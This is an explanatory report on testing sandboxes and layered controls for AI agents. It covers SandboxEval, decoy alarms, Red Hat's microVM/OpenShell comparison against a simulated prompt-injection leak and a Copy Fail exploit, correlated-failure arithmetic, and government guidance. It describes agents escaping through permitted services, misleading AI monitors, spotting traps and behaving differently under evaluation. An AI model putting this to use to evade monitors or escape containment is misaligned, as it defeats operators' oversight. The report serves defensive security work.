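Brown's kernel documentation lists a test suite for overlay file systems, which David Howells wrote and Amir Goldstein now maintains. It checks whether files in the merged directory behave correctly. One option, described in Goldstein's *ovl* (2018), turns on the newest overlay features and checks that files keep their identification numbers. Some programs use these numbers to recognise a file, but copy-up can change them.

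The unionmount test suite covered much more than the overlay tests in xfstests, a standard test collection for Linux file systems, but far fewer people ran it. Goldstein (2020), in *Running unionmount testsuite from xfstests*, therefore submitted patches that let testers run the suite from xfstests. The patches added 18 tests with different arrangements of layers, including several lower layers and overlays on top of other overlays.

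These tests are most useful to people who build or modify kernels. A pass is good evidence that ordinary edits, deletions and renames work, but weaker evidence about security. According to its documentation, the suite should be run as root, but the copy-up flaws let ordinary users gain privileges, so a tester also has to try copying privileged files as an ordinary user to catch them. The suite also can't detect a mistake in a container's settings, such as a shared folder that bypasses the overlay.

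### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests for systems that run code from AI models, and describes trying them on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, limits the code's resources and blocks nearly all network traffic.

| Group | Number of tests | Examples | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
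| Finding information | 19 | Processor details, folder contents, environment variables | Mostly allowed |
| Changing files | 17 | Creating, deleting, changing owner | Write access only in /proc and the temporary folder |
| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Web requests, name lookups, email | All denied |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, becoming root, shutting down | All denied |

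The most useful discovery in the first group was that Dyff's container had keys and network addresses in its environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. This led to a review of whether the container needed them. Most of the other information described only the container, so it offered little help in escaping.

All the network tests and attempts to shut down the machine succeeded on a researcher's laptop. This shows that someone who runs a model's code directly has little protection. The laptop results also make the results from Dyff more convincing, because they confirm that the tests work when nothing blocks them.

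Rabin and colleagues ran the information tests directly, but for file changes they checked only whether the program had permission. For dangerous operations they used safer substitutes, such as inferring from write access that a program might fill the disk. This was sensible on a system that might have been badly configured, but they acknowledge that the substitutes don't show for certain what the real action would do.

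A permission check gives the same result whether a write is redirected or reaches the original file, because the program has permission in both cases. It also misses flaws like Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail, which let a program change files it has no permission to write. An operator who uses SandboxEval should also try writing to test files from inside the sandbox, then check the originals from outside.

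Rabin and colleagues note that the suite doesn't cover every kind of attack. None of the 51 tests involves leaving a message in a service that the sandbox permits, which is how OpenAI's agents first communicated.

### Decoys that raise an alarm

Tests cover only the moments when somebody runs them, so operators can also use decoys to detect access between tests. The operator might put a fake password file outside the area an agent should be able to read, or create a key that grants no access but alerts the operator when anyone tries it. No legitimate job needs the decoy, so any use of it deserves investigation.

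The alarm has to come from something the agent can't control, such as the service that receives the key. A file's last-read time is unreliable in an overlay filesystem, because reading a file in the lower layer doesn't update that time. An alarm triggered by use of the key also misses an agent that reads the key without trying it.

A decoy that triggers no alert doesn't prove that the channel is closed. The agent may not have found the decoy, may have had no reason to use it, or may have recognised it as a trap.

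### One agent under three kinds of protection

In July 2026 Red Hat, a company that sells software for running containers, published *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, which compared three copies of the OpenCode coding agent with the same model and container image. The first ran in a Kata microVM. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that filters network traffic and uses Landlock and seccomp. The third had both protections.

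Red Hat tried two attacks on each copy. One simulated a prompt injection that makes the agent send its environment variables to an outsider. Red Hat sent the data without using the model, so the test assumed that the injection had already worked. A server stood in for the outsider and recorded anything it received.

The other attack used Copy Fail to alter a harmless marker file in the container image. Red Hat then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the marker there to check whether the change had spread.

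| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an outsider | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering a shared file with Copy Fail | No change | The other container read the altered file | No change |

The microVM let the leak through because it had no rule about where the agent could send data. OpenShell stopped it by allowing connections only to the server that ran the model. But OpenShell relies on the kernel to enforce file permissions, and Copy Fail is a kernel flaw.

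The Copy Fail attack failed in the microVM, where the marker stayed unchanged even when viewed by the attacking program. Red Hat attributes this to the way the microVM gets its files from the host. The test therefore did not show whether the microVM would contain a change that succeeded. The argument for containment rests on the microVM's separate kernel and memory.

Red Hat sells OpenShift, which includes the Kata microVMs, and recommends combining it with OpenShell. It also chose the attacks, one to suit each product. The results are still believable because they follow from how the two designs work, and Red Hat published the files needed to repeat the test. But two attacks can't show how often the combination would fail. For example, neither attack involved sending data through the one destination that OpenShell allowed.

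### When two layers count as two

Suppose that two controls each miss 1% of escape attempts. The chance that an attempt gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If the failures are unrelated, the last term is still 1%, so both controls miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of attempts. But an attempt that defeats one control is much more likely to defeat the other if both allow traffic to the same vulnerable service or accept the same stolen password. The table shows the size of this effect.

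| How the failures are related | Attempts that pass both, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 |
| Half of each control's misses have a shared cause | About 500 |
| Both controls miss exactly the same attempts | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the combination is about 50 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests, although each control still misses only 1%.

Testing the combined controls directly takes many attempts. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An operator needs about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Testing each control separately and multiplying the failure rates gives the combined rate only if the controls fail independently.

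Even a true success rate of 0.01% may be too high for a large system. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An average rate also doesn't show that a software flaw such as Copy Fail can work every time for an attacker who knows about it.

An operator can look for shared causes of failure by listing what each control depends on, such as a kernel, password, administrator or settings file, and checking what appears more than once. Red Hat warns that OpenShell's filter shares a kernel with the agent, so an attack on the kernel might alter the filter. Running OpenShell inside a microVM protects the host, but if the filter runs in the same microVM as the agent, a flaw in that microVM's kernel could still disable the filter. A filter outside the microVM, such as Docker's proxy on the host, avoids this dependency.

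It also helps to turn off one control at a time in a safe test environment, as Red Hat did in its comparison. When two controls are on, a blocked attempt doesn't show whether the second one works.

### What security agencies recommend

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend overlapping layers of protection and regular tests of whether agents can bypass communication barriers, monitors and other safeguards. They also say agents should have no write access to logs, so that they can't erase the evidence of a failure. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

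The NCSC's August advice describes four levels of network restriction, from unlimited access to no external network, with the model running locally. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust option. For other work, it advises operators to deny connections by default where possible, use several layers of isolation and regularly check their configurations. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that operators should separate the agent from its supporting infrastructure where they can. OpenAI's shared package service was an example of such infrastructure.

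Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that US agencies addressed the testing of advanced models in voluntary guidance in October. The agencies ask companies to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They advise using AI for this only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it went beyond its instructions. They also ask companies to search for unauthorised communication and for anything that would let an agent keep its access, and to work more with outside auditors.

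The US agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that this had become normal practice because the records are too large for people to read. An AI monitor may not be an independent layer, because the watched model's reasoning can mislead it, as happened in Anthropic's test.

### Why a clean test is not proof

A test can't find a flaw that nobody knows to look for. A container with the Copy Fail flaw could have passed every published test for almost nine years. Testing with known exploits is still worthwhile because it catches missing updates and old flaws that return.

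Tests also miss channels that are not in the inventory. SandboxEscapeBench's environments contained four escape routes that their designers had overlooked. An AI agent told to escape may find such routes, but if it finds none, it may only have lacked the ability, the budget or the willingness to try.

Records of real runs can reveal open channels that the tests missed, but only if the operator keeps the right records. Network logs kept outside the sandbox would record a connection even if the model didn't mention it, unlike the transcripts that Anthropic had to search.

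Unlike a fixed test script, an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, as the May guidance warns. The guidance suggests varying the conditions, including the tools available, the agent's autonomy and the presence of other agents. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how OpenAI's agents behaved together.
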